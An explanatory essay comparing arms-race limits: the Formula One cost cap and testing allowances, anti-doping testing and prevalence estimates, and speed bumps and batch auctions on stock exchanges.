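Knowledge is harder to price than parts. Engineers working on a road car may learn something useful for the race car, and their wages need not count toward the cap if the project qualifies as unrelated to Formula One. If a project stops meeting the FIA's conditions for that exemption, the team must add back the costs it excluded in the previous two years. The FIA (2023) says the audit of 2022 spending covered teams' other activities as well as their racing. But a new kind of wing has no market price, so auditors still have to judge what it was worth.

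Counting depreciation towards the cap gave teams another way around it, because they could gain by writing off equipment early, before write-offs counted. The FIA anticipated this, so a team that wrote down equipment between 2023 and 2025 and uses it for Formula One from 2026 must add the write-down to its capped costs.

### More testing for slower teams

A spending limit that is the same for every team can preserve the advantages some teams already have. When the cost cap began in 2021, the best teams had wind tunnels, simulators and expertise that they had built up without any limit, and their rivals could no longer outspend them to catch up. The FIA responds with inverse allocation, which gives lower-ranked contestants more of a permitted resource.

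The resource is aerodynamic testing, both in wind tunnels and in computer simulations of airflow. Teams test models no larger than 60% of full size, at wind speeds up to 50 metres per second. The FIA's *Section F* (2026) divides the year into six testing periods and sets a base limit for each. A team in position P, from first to tenth, gets

testing limit = base limit × (70% + 5% × (P − 1)).

Teams below tenth and new entrants get the same 115% as the tenth.

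| Limit in each testing period | First (70%) | Seventh (100%) | Tenth or lower (115%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind-tunnel runs | 224 | 320 | 368 |
| Hours with the wind on | 56 | 80 | 92 |
| Hours occupying the tunnel | 280 | 400 | 460 |
| New car shapes simulated | 1,400 | 2,000 | 2,300 |
| Computing, in million units | 4.2 | 6.0 | 6.9 |

The last-placed team gets a testing allowance 64% larger than the first-placed team's. If both kept their positions all year, the last could run its wind tunnel for 216 more hours and simulate 5,400 more shapes. A unit of computing is one processor core running at one gigahertz for an hour. With three-gigahertz cores, the leading team could run about 1,040 of them continuously for an eight-week period, and the last team about 1,710.

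The previous year's final standings determine each team's share of aerodynamic testing until late June, when the current standings replace them. McLaren, the 2025 champion, therefore began 2026 with the tightest limits (The Race, *The aero restrictions each F1 team will face in 2026*).

Testing by a sister company or an outside firm counts toward a team's allowance if the team receives the results. But the computing limit applies only to solving the equations of airflow. The FIA classes machine learning based on simulation results as post-processing, which does not count toward the limit, so teams have good reason to extract more from each simulation.

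### Audits and penalties

After each season, teams send their accounts to the FIA's Cost Cap Administration, with a report from an independent auditor. The team principal, chief executive, finance chief, technical director and ultimate owner must each sign a declaration that the accounts are accurate. Teams must keep their records, including employees' emails, for five years.

An overspend of less than 5% is a minor breach, which the team and the administration can settle between themselves. A larger overspend goes to a panel of judges. If they confirm it, the team must lose points in the constructors' (team) championship.

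Red Bull was the first team to overspend, exceeding the 2021 cap by £1.86 million, or 1.6%, after wrongly leaving out several costs, including catering. The FIA accepted that the overspend would have been about £433,000, or 0.37%, had the team handled a tax credit correctly. In October 2022 Red Bull settled by paying $7 million, roughly three times the overspend, and giving up 10% of its aerodynamic testing for a year. Its driver Max Verstappen kept the 2021 title, which he had won at the last race of the season. Under the 2026 rules, catering at factories and races no longer counts toward the cap.

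Fines do not count towards the cap, so a fine does not affect the performance of a team that has little room left under the cap but plenty of money. A cut in testing does affect the car. Red Bull's penalty reduces a champion's allowance from 70% to 63%, which lowers wind time in each period from 56 hours to about 50. Even so, Red Bull won 21 of the 22 races in 2023, most of them while the penalty was in force. It fell to third in the 2024 championship, and the lost testing may have contributed, since one year's research affects the next year's car. But the sliding scale was also limiting Red Bull's testing, and its rivals had improved.

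Later breaches have been smaller. All ten teams stayed under the 2022 cap. The FIA's review of 2024 found that one team, Aston Martin, had committed a procedural breach, meaning a failure to follow the reporting rules. The FIA called it very minor and attributed it to circumstances outside the team's control. The review of 2025 found that Alpine had committed a procedural breach, though it was under the cap, and that Williams had overspent. Williams had believed that the costs of changing its company structure were exempt. It paid a fine and lost 1.5% of its testing for a year, about 1.2 hours out of every 80.

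These reviews are slow. The one for 2025 took eight months and ended on 25 November 2026, when the next season was nearly over. A team that overspends can therefore benefit for a whole championship before any penalty begins, but a team that plans to compete for many years cannot ignore the risk of a later one.

### Help for engine makers that fall behind

Engine makers have a separate cap of $190 million in 2026. They must also register their engine designs and can make only limited changes afterward. A manufacturer that starts with a weak engine could therefore stay behind for years, however much it was willing to spend.

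In 2026 the FIA introduced Additional Development and Upgrade Opportunities, or ADUO, to let manufacturers with weaker engines catch up. The FIA measures each combustion engine during races and compares it with the best one. According to the FIA's *Power Ups* (2026), manufacturers at least 2% behind may make extra upgrades and leave some development costs out of their cap.

| Shortfall against the best engine | Extra upgrades | Extra spending in each review period |
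|---|---|---|
| 2% to under 4% | One this season, one next | Up to $3.0 million |
| 4–6% | Two this season, two next | Up to $4.65 million |
| 6–8% | Two this season, two next | Up to $6.35 million |
| 8–10% | Two this season, two next | Up to $8.0 million |
| 10% or more | Two this season, two next | Up to $11.0 million |

In 2026 manufacturers in the last group could also bring forward up to $8 million from future years' caps. Even the largest regular allowance is under 6% of the engine cap, and the manufacturer must still use it to design a better engine. The FIA loosened the scheme during the season to help Honda. Rival manufacturers supported the idea because they did not want a major carmaker stuck at the back, as The Race's *Delayed green light for F1 rules change to help struggling Honda* (2026) reports.

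In the first results, Red Bull, which built its engine with Ford, had the strongest combustion engine. Mercedes was 2–4% behind, and Audi, Ferrari and Honda were more than 4% behind, according to PlanetF1's *FIA announces ADUO recipients as current engine benchmark confirmed* (2026). Mercedes thus received an extra upgrade in a season it was dominating. By about 10 November, it had 652 points and second-placed Ferrari had 510, according to the standings published with Hegedűs's *Megjöttek a legfrissebb ADUO-adatok* (2026).

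Mercedes qualified for help because the FIA measures only the combustion engine, which supplies just over half the power. The electrical system supplies the rest, and results also depend on the quality of the car. In 2025 the FIA offered manufacturers a more complicated formula that included factors such as turbo pressure, but they preferred a simple one. A simple measure is easier to check, but it can direct help to a team that does not need it. Grandprix.com's *FIA grants no new engine concessions after second review* (2026) reports that the second review awarded no further upgrades and that the FIA may refine the scheme. IANS's *No F1 manufacturer to get extra upgrade tokens* (2026) reports that the third review awarded none either.

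### Has the championship become closer?

The constructors' standings allow a rough comparison. The champion's share of all points shows how far one team dominated. The Herfindahl index, the sum of every team's squared share, shows how concentrated the points were across the field. It would be 0.10 if ten teams scored equally and 1 if one team took every point.

| Season | Champion | Champion's share of points | Herfindahl index |
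|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Mercedes | 32% | 0.227 |
| 2019 | Mercedes | 35% | 0.223 |
| 2020 | Mercedes | 33% | 0.193 |
| 2021, first with the cap | Mercedes | 28% | 0.195 |
| 2022 | Red Bull | 32% | 0.220 |
| 2023 | Red Bull | 35% | 0.208 |
| 2024 | McLaren | 25% | 0.206 |
| 2025 | McLaren | 32% | 0.190 |

The average index fell only slightly, from 0.214 in the three seasons before the cap to 0.204 in the five after it. The two measures can also rank seasons differently. In 2024 four teams each won at least four races and the champion's share was the lowest in the table, yet the index was higher than in 2020 because those four teams left the other six with little.

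A similar gap remained in November 2026, when the fourth team had 398 points and the fifth had 114. The cap and the testing scale may have helped the leading teams catch one another more than they helped the rest of the field catch up.

The strongest evidence against a permanent lock-in is McLaren's rise from fifth in 2022 to champion in 2024. Red Bull's domination in 2023 did not last, even though its rivals could not outspend it. But new aerodynamic rules in 2022 and new car and engine rules in 2026 also changed the order. We cannot tell from the standings alone how much of the change came from the cap, the testing scale or the technical rules.

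### The incentive to finish lower

Inverse allocation rewards failure, which can tempt contestants to lose on purpose. North American sports leagues have long had this problem, known as tanking, because the clubs with the worst records generally get the first choice of new players in their drafts. The temptation is strongest in basketball, where one star matters so much. The Philadelphia 76ers, who had spent several seasons trading established players for future picks, won 10 of 82 games in 2015–16 and got the first pick.

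The NBA introduced a lottery in 1985 so that the worst club could no longer be sure of picking first. In 2019 it cut that club's chance of the first pick from 25% to 14% and gave the next two clubs the same chance, so finishing last no longer gave a club better odds of the first pick than finishing third from last. Clubs were still tempted to lose, and in 2023 the league fined the Dallas Mavericks $750,000 for resting players in a late-season game that they preferred to lose.

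A Formula One team gains much less by losing than a basketball club does. Dropping one place gives the team 16 more wind-tunnel runs, four more hours of wind-on time and 100 more simulated shapes per testing period, but a lower final position also means less prize money. A team might want to be one place lower on the day in June when the FIA resets the scale, but any points it gave up to get there would still be missing from its total in December. A basketball club with no hope of reaching the playoffs gives up far less by losing its last games.

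The scale probably has more influence on when a team stops improving its current car. Ferrari ended most aerodynamic work on its 2025 car in April of that year to concentrate on the new rules for 2026. It finished fourth, after coming second in 2024, and so began 2026 with 85% of the base testing limit instead of the 75% allowed for second place. The new rules were reason enough to switch early, but the extra testing partly made up for the lost places.

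ADUO has sharper thresholds. A manufacturer whose engine is 3.9% behind the best gets one extra upgrade per season, while a manufacturer 4% behind gets two. A manufacturer just short of a threshold could therefore gain by running its engine slightly below full power in the measured races. The FIA reduces this incentive by granting upgrades only the first time a manufacturer qualifies in a season. A manufacturer that has not qualified in either of the first two reviews cannot qualify in the third.

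## Anti-doping rules as limits on performance enhancement

Enforcing a limit on drugs depends on testing athletes at the right moment, because a banned drug may leave the body within days or hours. Formula One's auditors, by contrast, can read a team's accounts months after a season ends. The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA), which governments and the Olympic movement fund jointly, sets the rules for most international sports.

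### Why an athlete dopes

Suppose two equally good athletes compete each season for a prize worth 100. If both are clean or both dope, each wins half the time. If only one dopes, that athlete wins 80% of the time. Doping costs its user 5 in money and damage to health. Without testing, one athlete's expected payoffs are as follows:

| | Rival is clean | Rival dopes |
|---|---|---|
| Stay clean | 50 | 20 |
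| Dope | 75 | 45 |

Doping raises an athlete's payoff by 25 whether or not the rival dopes, so both dope. Each then gets 45, but would have got 50 if neither doped. Like Frank's job candidates who all buy expensive suits, both athletes bear a cost and neither gains an advantage over the other.

Testing changes the choice only if the expected penalty is greater than 25. If a ban costs an athlete 50 for each season missed, the net gain from doping is

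25 − (chance of detection × 50 × seasons banned).

| Chance of detection in a season | Two-year ban | Four-year ban | Eight-year ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 24 | 23 | 21 |
| 5% | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| 10% | 15 | 5 | −15 |
| 20% | 5 | −15 | −55 |

A four-year ban deters these athletes only if the chance of detection is above 12.5%. Longer bans can make up for weak detection, but not for athletes close to retirement. An athlete with one season left loses at most 50, however long the ban, so deterring that athlete requires a detection chance above 50%.

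Some athletes would also feel guilty about doping to beat a clean rival. Suppose an athlete feels guilt worth 30 about this, but none about beating a doped rival. That athlete does better by staying clean against a clean rival (a payoff of 50 rather than 45) and by doping against a doped one (45 rather than 20). The number of athletes who dope can then depend on what they believe about their rivals.

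### How the testing works

The rules start with a list of prohibited substances and methods. WADA revises it every year. A substance can go on the list if it meets two of three criteria: it can improve performance, it may harm health, and it violates the spirit of sport. Athletes who need a listed drug for medical reasons can apply for an exemption. China's national agency received 160 applications in 2025 and granted 53, according to CHINADA (2026).

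Leading athletes must tell testers where they will be for one hour each day, so that a tester can arrive without warning. Three missed tests or filing failures within twelve months count as a violation, even if the athlete never tests positive. Britain's anti-doping agency, UKAD, confirmed ten such failures and five positive tests in the last quarter of 2025, according to its *UK Anti-Doping concludes 2025 testing programme with over 8,400 tests conducted*.

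Testers need this information because many drugs work best in training. An athlete can build muscle or red blood cells with a drug, stop taking it before a race, and still benefit on race day. The International Testing Agency, which runs tests for federations and major events, collected more than 44,400 samples in 2024, 54.6% of them out of competition, according to ITA (2025).

The athlete biological passport looks for the effects of doping instead of the drug itself. Cycling introduced it in 2009 and athletics in 2011. Its blood module follows haemoglobin, which carries oxygen, and reticulocytes, which are newly made red blood cells. *Altitude and Erythropoietin*, a review of the method, gives the formula for one of its two main markers:

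OFF-score = haemoglobin in grams per litre − 60 × √(reticulocyte percentage).

Erythropoietin (EPO), a hormone that stimulates the body to make red cells, raises haemoglobin. When an athlete stops taking it, the body has more red cells than it needs and makes fewer new ones, called reticulocytes. Higher haemoglobin and fewer reticulocytes both raise the athlete's score. An athlete with haemoglobin of 150 and 1% reticulocytes scores 90. If haemoglobin rises to 165 and reticulocytes fall to 0.49%, the score is 123. A statistical model uses the athlete's earlier samples to calculate a personal range, and experts examine any result outside it.

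Personal limits can catch changes that a population-wide limit would miss, but altitude training, illness and blood loss also change the markers. *Prohibited Olympic Medalist with PIEZO1 VUS Who Claims Innocence* defends an athlete whose haemoglobin fell outside his own range in 2 of 43 valid samples, but never outside the normal range for the population. One result followed a legal blood donation, and the authorities later dropped that result from the case.

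Agencies can also store samples for up to ten years and retest them as laboratory methods improve. Sport Ireland reports that it put 108 samples into long-term storage in 2024. Retests of samples from the 2008 and 2012 Olympics exposed more than 100 athletes who had originally passed. Retesting raises the chance that doping is eventually detected, but athletes who have retired by then no longer fear a ban, only the loss of medals and reputation.

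National agencies and sports federations conduct most of these tests. WADA accredits the laboratories, checks that agencies follow the rules, and can appeal their decisions. If WADA declares a national agency non-compliant, the country may lose the right to host championships or to compete under its own flag.

### How many athletes dope

Few anti-doping samples test positive, and the share fell from 1.42% in 2018 (LawInSport, *WADA publishes 2018 Testing Figures Report*, 2020) to 0.80% of 288,865 samples in 2023 (Athletics Africa, *WADA publishes 2023 Testing Figures Report*). At the Paris Olympics, testers had found five positives among 4,150 athletes by September 2024 (francetvinfo.fr, *Paris 2024 : 39% des sportifs ont été contrôlés pendant les Jeux olympiques*, 2024).

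Anonymous surveys give much higher figures. The best known come from *Doping in Two Elite Athletics Competitions Assessed by Randomized-Response Surveys*, by Ulrich, Pope and colleagues, which surveyed 2,167 athletes at the 2011 World Championships in Athletics in Daegu and the Pan-Arab Games in Doha. Each athlete thought of someone whose birthday they knew. If the birthday fell on the first ten days of a month, they answered whether it was in the first half of the year. Otherwise, they answered whether they had knowingly doped in the past twelve months. Nobody else could tell which question an athlete was answering, so a "yes" did not reveal whether that athlete had doped.

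About 67.1% of athletes should have received the doping question, and half of the rest should have said yes to the birthday question. The estimate is therefore

share who doped = (share answering yes − 0.329 × 0.5) / 0.671.

The estimate was 43.6% for Daegu, which is what the formula gives if 45.7% answer yes, and 57.1% for Doha. About 93% of the athletes approached took part, so refusals can explain little of the result. But some athletes answered suspiciously fast, and excluding the fastest 30% or more lowered the estimates to 30–31% for Daegu and 45–49% for Doha.

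Many of the same athletes in Daegu, and a separate group in Doha, also answered a second survey. It showed them four statements about birthdays and one about doping, and they reported only how many were true. The results, published in the paper *Hidden figures* (Petróczi, Cruyff and colleagues, 2022), were far lower than those from the first survey. Andrea Petróczi also co-wrote the first study.

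| Past-year doping | Daegu | Doha |
|---|---|---|
| Birthday-or-doping question, all answers | 43.6% | 57.1% |
| Same question, without the fastest answers | 30–31% | 45–49% |
| Counting method, first analysis | 21.2% | 10.6% |
| Counting method, allowing for miscounts | At least 36.7% | At least 39.9% |
| Positive tests at the event | 0.5% | 3.6% |

Petróczi and colleagues argue that many athletes do not follow the instructions in such surveys, and that a higher estimate is not necessarily more accurate. Athletes who answer at random push the first method's estimate towards 50%, which is suspiciously close to its results. But random answers cannot explain the whole gap. To turn a true rate of 21.2% in Daegu into 43.6%, nearly four fifths of the athletes would have had to answer at random. The 57.1% estimate is above 50%, so random answers alone cannot explain it, although athletes who hurriedly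 kept pressing "yes" could have produced it.

The counting method has a serious problem of its own. Both surveys in Doha also asked about vitamins and other supplements. The first method gave an estimate of 70.1% for their use, close to the figure in other research, while the counting method gave 8.6%. Ulrich, Cléret and colleagues (2023) suggest in their reply, *Assessing the Prevalence of Doping Among Elite Athletes*, that athletes lost track while adding up true statements in their heads. Their model of such mistakes gives the higher figures in the table. The supplement results make the lowest doping estimates hard to believe, but they do not prove the highest ones are right.

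Surveys of other athletes point to a lower typical rate. Sagoe, Cruyff and colleagues (2026), in *Doping Prevalence in Sport from Indirect Estimation Models*, combined 34 studies and estimated that 14.1% of competitive athletes in multi-sport samples had doped in the past year (confidence interval 8.9% to 21.1%). Most of the studies were European, and many covered athletes below world level. Where researchers checked, an average of 29% of respondents had not followed the survey instructions. In *Doping Prevalence among U.S. Elite Athletes Subject to Drug Testing*, between 6.5% and 9.2% of athletes reported past-year use when asked directly. Sagoe and colleagues put violations, some of them unintentional, at 0.6–0.7% of tested athletes a year.

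The disagreement matters for deterrence because it changes the estimated chance that testing catches a doper. If 43.6% of the 440 athletes tested in Daegu had doped, the tests there caught 2 of about 192 dopers, or 1%. If the true rate was 21.2%, they caught 2%. The same calculation for Doha gives either 6% or 34%. A doping athlete who faces ten independent tests a year, each with a 1% chance of detecting doping, has just under a 10% chance of being caught that year. Under the payoffs in the table, a four-year ban would not quite deter that athlete.

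### Did the passport reduce blood doping?

Faiss, Saugy and colleagues (2020), in *Prevalence Estimate of Blood Doping in Elite Track and Field Athletes*, examined whether blood doping fell after athletics adopted the passport. They used 3,683 blood samples, one from every athlete at each of the 2011 and 2013 World Championships. They combined seven blood measurements into a score and compared its distribution with those of two simulated populations, one clean and one taking small doses of EPO. The closer the real distribution was to the doped one, the higher the estimated rate of doping.

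Among endurance athletes, the estimate fell from 18% in 2011 to 15% in 2013, but the change was not statistically significant. Two years may have been too short for the passport to work, since it needs several samples from each athlete. The two events are also hard to compare because the Moscow laboratory, which analysed the 2013 samples, produced systematically lower scores than those from Daegu, and the researchers had to correct for the difference. Race times are not a reliable guide either, because new shoes have made distance runners faster since the passport began.

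The passport may have changed doses more than the number of dopers. It works partly as a cap, because too much EPO pushes an athlete's blood values outside their personal range, while small amounts may not. Faiss and colleagues note that direct tests can also detect low doses only for a short time. If athletes respond by taking smaller doses, the passport reduces the advantage and the danger of doping even when nobody is caught.

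### Who tests the testers

A national anti-doping agency tests the athletes its own country wants to see win. The Russian state exploited this conflict of interest to hide its athletes' doping. Richard McLaren, a Canadian law professor whom WADA had asked to investigate, reported in 2016 that more than 1,000 Russian athletes had been involved in the scheme or benefited from it. At the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi, laboratory staff passed samples through a hole in the wall at night, and security officers replaced the urine with clean urine collected months earlier. Athletes protected in this way have almost no chance of being caught, so the length of the ban does little to deter them.

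National figures are hard to interpret because a low rate may come from clean athletes or poor testing, and a high one may reflect well-targeted testing. China's anti-doping agency reported 28 violations in 2025 after 29,007 tests. In India, 260 of 7,113 samples were positive in 2024, according to National Herald's *India tops global doping violations list in WADA 2024 testing report*.

In June 2026 WADA announced measures to keep the host country's anti-doping agency from planning tests, choosing which athletes to test or handling results at major events (Xinhua's *WADA to reinforce independence of anti-doping program at major events* (2026)). An independent body would do this work instead, as already happens at the Olympics. The host agency could still help with logistics, education and police contacts. But most tests take place between events, when national agencies keep a large role.

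WADA's independence is also disputed. Twenty-three Chinese swimmers tested positive in January 2021 for trimetazidine, a banned heart drug. China's anti-doping agency attributed the results to contaminated food, WADA did not appeal, and the swimmers remained free to compete at the Tokyo Olympics. The United States stopped paying its WADA dues in protest and by 2026 owed $11.4 million for three years, according to Carveth (2026), in *WADA President Says Doping-Free Sport Does Not Exist*. The country lost its seat on WADA's executive committee in January 2025. Congress has set aside $3.7 million for WADA but will not release it until outside auditors have reviewed the organization.

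WADA's board nevertheless approved a budget of $56.3 million for 2027, up 8.5%. The missing American money is a modest share of that, but WADA's risk committee now considers finance the agency's biggest risk, and WADA has already cut some research funding. Governments that fund WADA also have athletes competing, so one side can see withholding money as a demand for honest testing while the other sees it as pressure on the agency.

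### The Enhanced Games

The Enhanced Games, a competition that permits banned drugs, gave athletes a way to compete outside the anti-doping system, just as rival leagues have given players a way to avoid wage restraints. At the first event, in Las Vegas on 24 May 2026, winners received $250,000, and the prize for a time faster than a world record was $1 million (The Washington Times (2026)).

Only one of the 22 events at the Enhanced Games produced a time faster than the official record. The Greek swimmer Kristian Gkolomeev finished the 50 metres freestyle in 20.81 seconds, beating the record by 0.07 seconds, according to Bangor University (2026). He wore a suit that official competitions ban, and he had swum a comparable time in a demonstration the year before. Three winners said they had not taken drugs. One of them, Fred Kerley, won the 100 metres in 9.97 seconds after predicting that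 the world record of 9.58 would fall. He had run 9.81 at the Paris Olympics, as AP's *Kerley runs 9.97 at Enhanced Games* reports.

The results fell short of the organisers' promises, but they are weak evidence about the effect of drugs. Only 42 athletes took part, according to Front Office Sports (2026), and a talented clean athlete can beat a less talented doped one. The money may attract athletes more than the drugs do. Hunter Armstrong, an American swimmer who says he raced clean, said afterwards that eight national-team swimmers had asked him how to enter the next event (Stewart (2026), in *Hunter Armstrong On Racing Clean At Enhanced Games*).

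### Should sport permit enhancement?

Supporters of permitting drugs argue that a ban that catches few dopers mainly hurts the athletes who obey it. In the payoff table, a clean athlete with a doped rival gets 20 but would get 45 if allowed to take the same drug. Open use would also let doctors supervise doses, and athletes would no longer have to report their movements every day. The argument is strongest if most athletes already dope. The Enhanced Games assumes a high rate in its promotional material, but *Health and Performance Challenges in the Era of Human Enhancement* concludes that most athletes under WADA's rules probably do not use banned substances.

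Permitting doping would also give athletes a reason to keep raising the dose. The payoff table includes only a single dose, which lowers an athlete's payoff by 5, but once both athletes take it, either can gain by taking more. If the other matches the larger dose, each still wins half the time, but with more harm to their health. *Erythropoiesis-Targeted Doping in Sports*, a 2026 review, describes the cardiovascular risks of drugs that increase red blood cells. An athlete who refused those risks would still get the payoff of 20 that permission was supposed to raise.

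Sport could instead permit drugs up to a safe limit. Cycling tried something similar in 1997, before it had a test for EPO, by barring male riders from racing if red cells made up more than 50% of their blood. The rule restrained the most dangerous use, but it gave riders a level to aim for. Someone with a natural level of 42% could add eight percentage points, while a rival at 48% could add only two. A limit on doses would also need much of the present system, including unannounced tests, to catch athletes who exceeded it.

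## Speed bumps and batch auctions on stock exchanges

High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within millionths of a second, spend heavily on being slightly faster than each other. A stock exchange can change its own rules so that the extra speed stops paying, and then nobody has to inspect the traders. Anti-doping agencies, by contrast, have to test athletes one by one, because the prize still goes to whoever runs fastest, drugged or not. Two kinds of rule could restrain the traders. Speed bumps briefly delay incoming orders, and frequent batch auctions collect orders for a moment and fill them together at one price.

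### How a few microseconds win a trade

Most exchanges trade continuously. They keep a list of standing offers to buy and sell, called the order book, and process each new message as it arrives. Offers at the best price trade first, and among offers at the same price, the earliest trades first. Many offers come from market makers, firms that stand ready both to buy and to sell and earn the spread, the gap between their two prices.

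Suppose a share is worth £10.00, and a market maker offers to buy 1,000 shares at £9.99 or sell 1,000 at £10.01. Then the price of a related futures contract jumps in Chicago, and every fast firm can work out that the share is now worth £10.05. The offer to sell at £10.01 is stale, and the market maker races to cancel it before its rivals can buy.

| Time after the news | Message reaching the exchange | Result |
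|---|---|---|
| 95 microseconds | Trader A buys 1,000 shares at £10.01 | Trade |
| 97 microseconds | Trader B tries to buy 1,000 at £10.01 | Fails, nothing left |
| 100 microseconds | Market maker cancels its offer | Too late |

Trader A has made £40 at the market maker's expense without knowing anything the others didn't. Profiting from public information by reacting to it first is called latency arbitrage. Trader A would have made the same £40 whether the lead was a microsecond or a second.

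Matching everyone else's speed does not protect the market maker. If five equally fast firms react to the news, one cancelling and four buying, the exchange is equally likely to handle any of their messages first, so the market maker loses four times out of five. It recovers the losses from ordinary investors through the spread. Suppose four investors trade 1,000 shares each between one price jump and the next. The market maker earns a penny a share from them, or £40. Each lost race costs it £40, so it loses £32 on average and keeps £8. Each of the other four firms wins one race in five, which is also worth £8 on average. No firm would gain by changing roles, so the spread stays the same, and the five firms share the £40 that the investors paid.

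If one firm then becomes a microsecond faster than the rest, it wins every race and makes £40 instead of £8. The others have to match it, and once they have, each firm is back to £8 minus the cost of the new equipment. The prize is still £40, so the next microsecond is worth as much as the last one. This example is based on the model in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015), in which firms end up spending the whole prize on speed.

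Budish, Cramton and Shim studied the gaps between the prices of two near-identical investments, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index and a fund that tracks the same index. The typical gap lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011. Competition had raised the speed needed to profit from the gaps without making them smaller or rarer, and the researchers estimated the profits from this one pair at about $75 million a year. Firms have since paid for microwave links between cities, rooftop space near exchanges and trading programs built into hardware, and they now measure their leads in microseconds or nanoseconds.

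### Clearing orders together

Budish, Cramton and Shim propose that exchanges replace continuous trading with auctions held at short intervals, for example every tenth of a second. An exchange would treat all orders that arrive within the same interval as simultaneous, and every trade in an auction would take place at the same price.

In an example auction, buyers bid for 300 shares at up to £10.05, 200 at up to £10.03 and 400 at up to £10.01. Sellers offer 200 shares at £9.98 or more, 300 at £10.01 or more and 300 at £10.03 or more.

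| Price | Shares buyers want | Shares sellers offer | Shares that can trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| £10.00 | 900 | 200 | 200 |
| £10.01 | 900 | 500 | 500 |
| £10.02 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| £10.03 | 500 | 800 | 500 |
| £10.04 | 300 | 800 | 300 |

The two sides match exactly only at £10.02, so 500 shares trade at that price. The buyers who bid £10.05 and £10.03 both pay £10.02, regardless of who ordered first.

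Batching protects the market maker in two ways. First, the market maker usually has time to cancel an outdated offer before the auction. A rival that is five microseconds faster benefits from its lead only if the news arrives in the last instant before the auction, which happens about once in 20,000 times when auctions are a tenth of a second apart. Second, if the market maker fails to cancel an offer at £10.01, several traders who know the share is worth £10.05 have to compete for it on price rather than speed. A bid of £10.03 loses to one of £10.04, and the auction price rises to about £10.05, which the market maker receives.

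Traders may buy any equipment they like under this rule, but it is no longer worth much. Nobody therefore needs to verify what the traders do, as they would with a spending cap.

### How much the races cost

For years nobody could measure latency arbitrage across a whole market, because public data show only successful orders. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) measured it with 2.2 billion messages, including failed attempts to buy, sell or cancel, which the London Stock Exchange provided at the request of Britain's financial regulator. The messages covered the 350 largest British companies over nine weeks in 2015. The paper counted a race whenever at least two participants acted on the same share at the same price at almost the same time, and some succeeded while others failed.

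An average share in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The most common gap between the winner and the first loser was 5 to 10 microseconds. In about 4% of races, the winner's message reached the exchange slightly later than the loser's, but small random delays inside the exchange's computers reversed the order. Six firms won 82% of the races and made 87% of the losing attempts. They did most of the trading against outdated offers, while other firms supplied 58% of the offers that the winners took.

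A typical race was worth about £2, and in a fifth of races the winner had lost money one second later. But races made up 22% of all trading in FTSE 100 shares. For every £10,000 traded outside the races, the winners' profits came to about 53p, while the effective spread, the usual measure of what investors pay to trade, was just over £3. The researchers conclude that ending latency arbitrage would make trading about 17% cheaper.

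Aquilina and colleagues estimate that the prize for winning these races is worth about £60 million a year in Britain and $5 billion across the world's stock markets. The global estimate ranges from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion, depending on how close together messages must be to count as a race. It is less certain than the British one because it extrapolates from nine weeks of data in one country. One of the researchers had also proposed batch auctions as the remedy. Even so, the British measurements are the best available because they directly record the firms that lost each race. Aquilina and colleagues acknowledge that the cost is too small for households to worry about when saving for retirement. It does matter to large investors and to the few firms that share the prize.

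### Speed bumps

The best-known speed bump belongs to IEX, an American exchange that Michael Lewis made famous in *Flash Boys*. IEX delays every message by 350 microseconds in each direction. Trader A would still win the race above with this delay, because its order would arrive after 445 microseconds, trader B's after 447 and the cancellation after 450.

The delay protects a different kind of order, the pegged order, which has no fixed price but follows the best prices on other exchanges. IEX's own computers update the order's price without going through the delay, so they have 350 microseconds to do so before a fast trader can reach it. In its 2016 order approving the exchange, *In the Matter of the Application of Investors' Exchange, LLC*, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) accepted that the delay would make it harder for traders to exploit pegged orders whose prices were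 out of date.

IEX's approval took ten months and drew nearly 450 comment letters, according to JD Supra. Nasdaq, the New York Stock Exchange and BATS all opposed it (Fortune, 2016). American rules forbid an exchange from executing a trade at a worse price than another exchange is showing, so approval would oblige IEX's rivals to respect its prices. *Beyond the Speed Bump* (GW Regulatory Studies Center, 2016) describes the rivals' objection that a delayed price might no longer be there when an order reached it. The SEC (2016) decided that exchanges must honour prices even when they are subject to a small delay.

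An asymmetric speed bump delays only the orders that take a standing offer and lets cancellations through at once. In the example, trader A's purchase would arrive after 445 microseconds and the cancellation after 100, so the market maker would cancel in time. This removes the race over stale offers, but regulators have been much warier of it. The Chicago Stock Exchange proposed such a delay and met strong opposition from larger exchanges. The owner of the New York Stock Exchange then bought the Chicago exchange and withdrew the proposal in 2018. In 2019 the US futures regulator let ICE Futures delay some orders for gold and silver contracts by three milliseconds. But in February 2020 the SEC refused a four-millisecond delay at Cboe's EDGA exchange, because Cboe had not shown that the rule would treat traders fairly.

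The worry about fairness is that the market maker can also use the extra time against ordinary investors. A pension fund that wants 5,000 shares may have to buy them on several exchanges at once. A market maker that sees the first purchases elsewhere can cancel its offer on the exchange with the delay before the fund's order gets through, which means the displayed offer was never really available. Market makers on the other exchanges are then left with more of the large orders that tend to move prices against them.

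Studies disagree about the effect of a speed bump in Canada. In 2015 the exchange TSX Alpha began to impose a delay of one to three milliseconds on most orders that take standing offers. Haoming Chen, Sean Foley and their co-authors found that trading costs rose across the Canadian market, but Lisa Anderson and colleagues found no such effect. TSX Alpha changed its fees at the same time, so it is hard to isolate the delay's effect.

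The SEC has since moved back towards allowing delays. In 2025 it approved an options exchange run by IEX. According to the SEC, the exchange would delay incoming orders and quotes just long enough for IEX to obtain current market data. Citadel Securities, one of the largest market makers, asked a federal appeals court to overturn the approval.

### Why exchanges keep the race going

Exchanges can restrict rivalry among their members. The Chicago Board of Trade once barred members from changing their prices for certain grain after hours, and the Supreme Court upheld the rule in 1918. *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation* (Budish, Lee and Shim, 2024) explains why no large exchange has adopted batch auctions, even though one that did ought to attract customers from all the others if the auctions would make trading cheaper.

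American exchanges earn very little from trading fees. All of them offer the same shares, and brokers can send an order to whichever has the best price, so competition has pushed the average fee down to $0.0001 per share for each side of a trade. Exchanges make more money from selling speed, in the form of fast data feeds and the right to put a computer next to their own, and only Nasdaq can sell a place next to Nasdaq's machines. The three main exchange groups took in between $675 million and $790 million from these services in 2015, several times what they earned in trading fees. By 2022 the figure was probably $1.3 billion to $1.5 billion.

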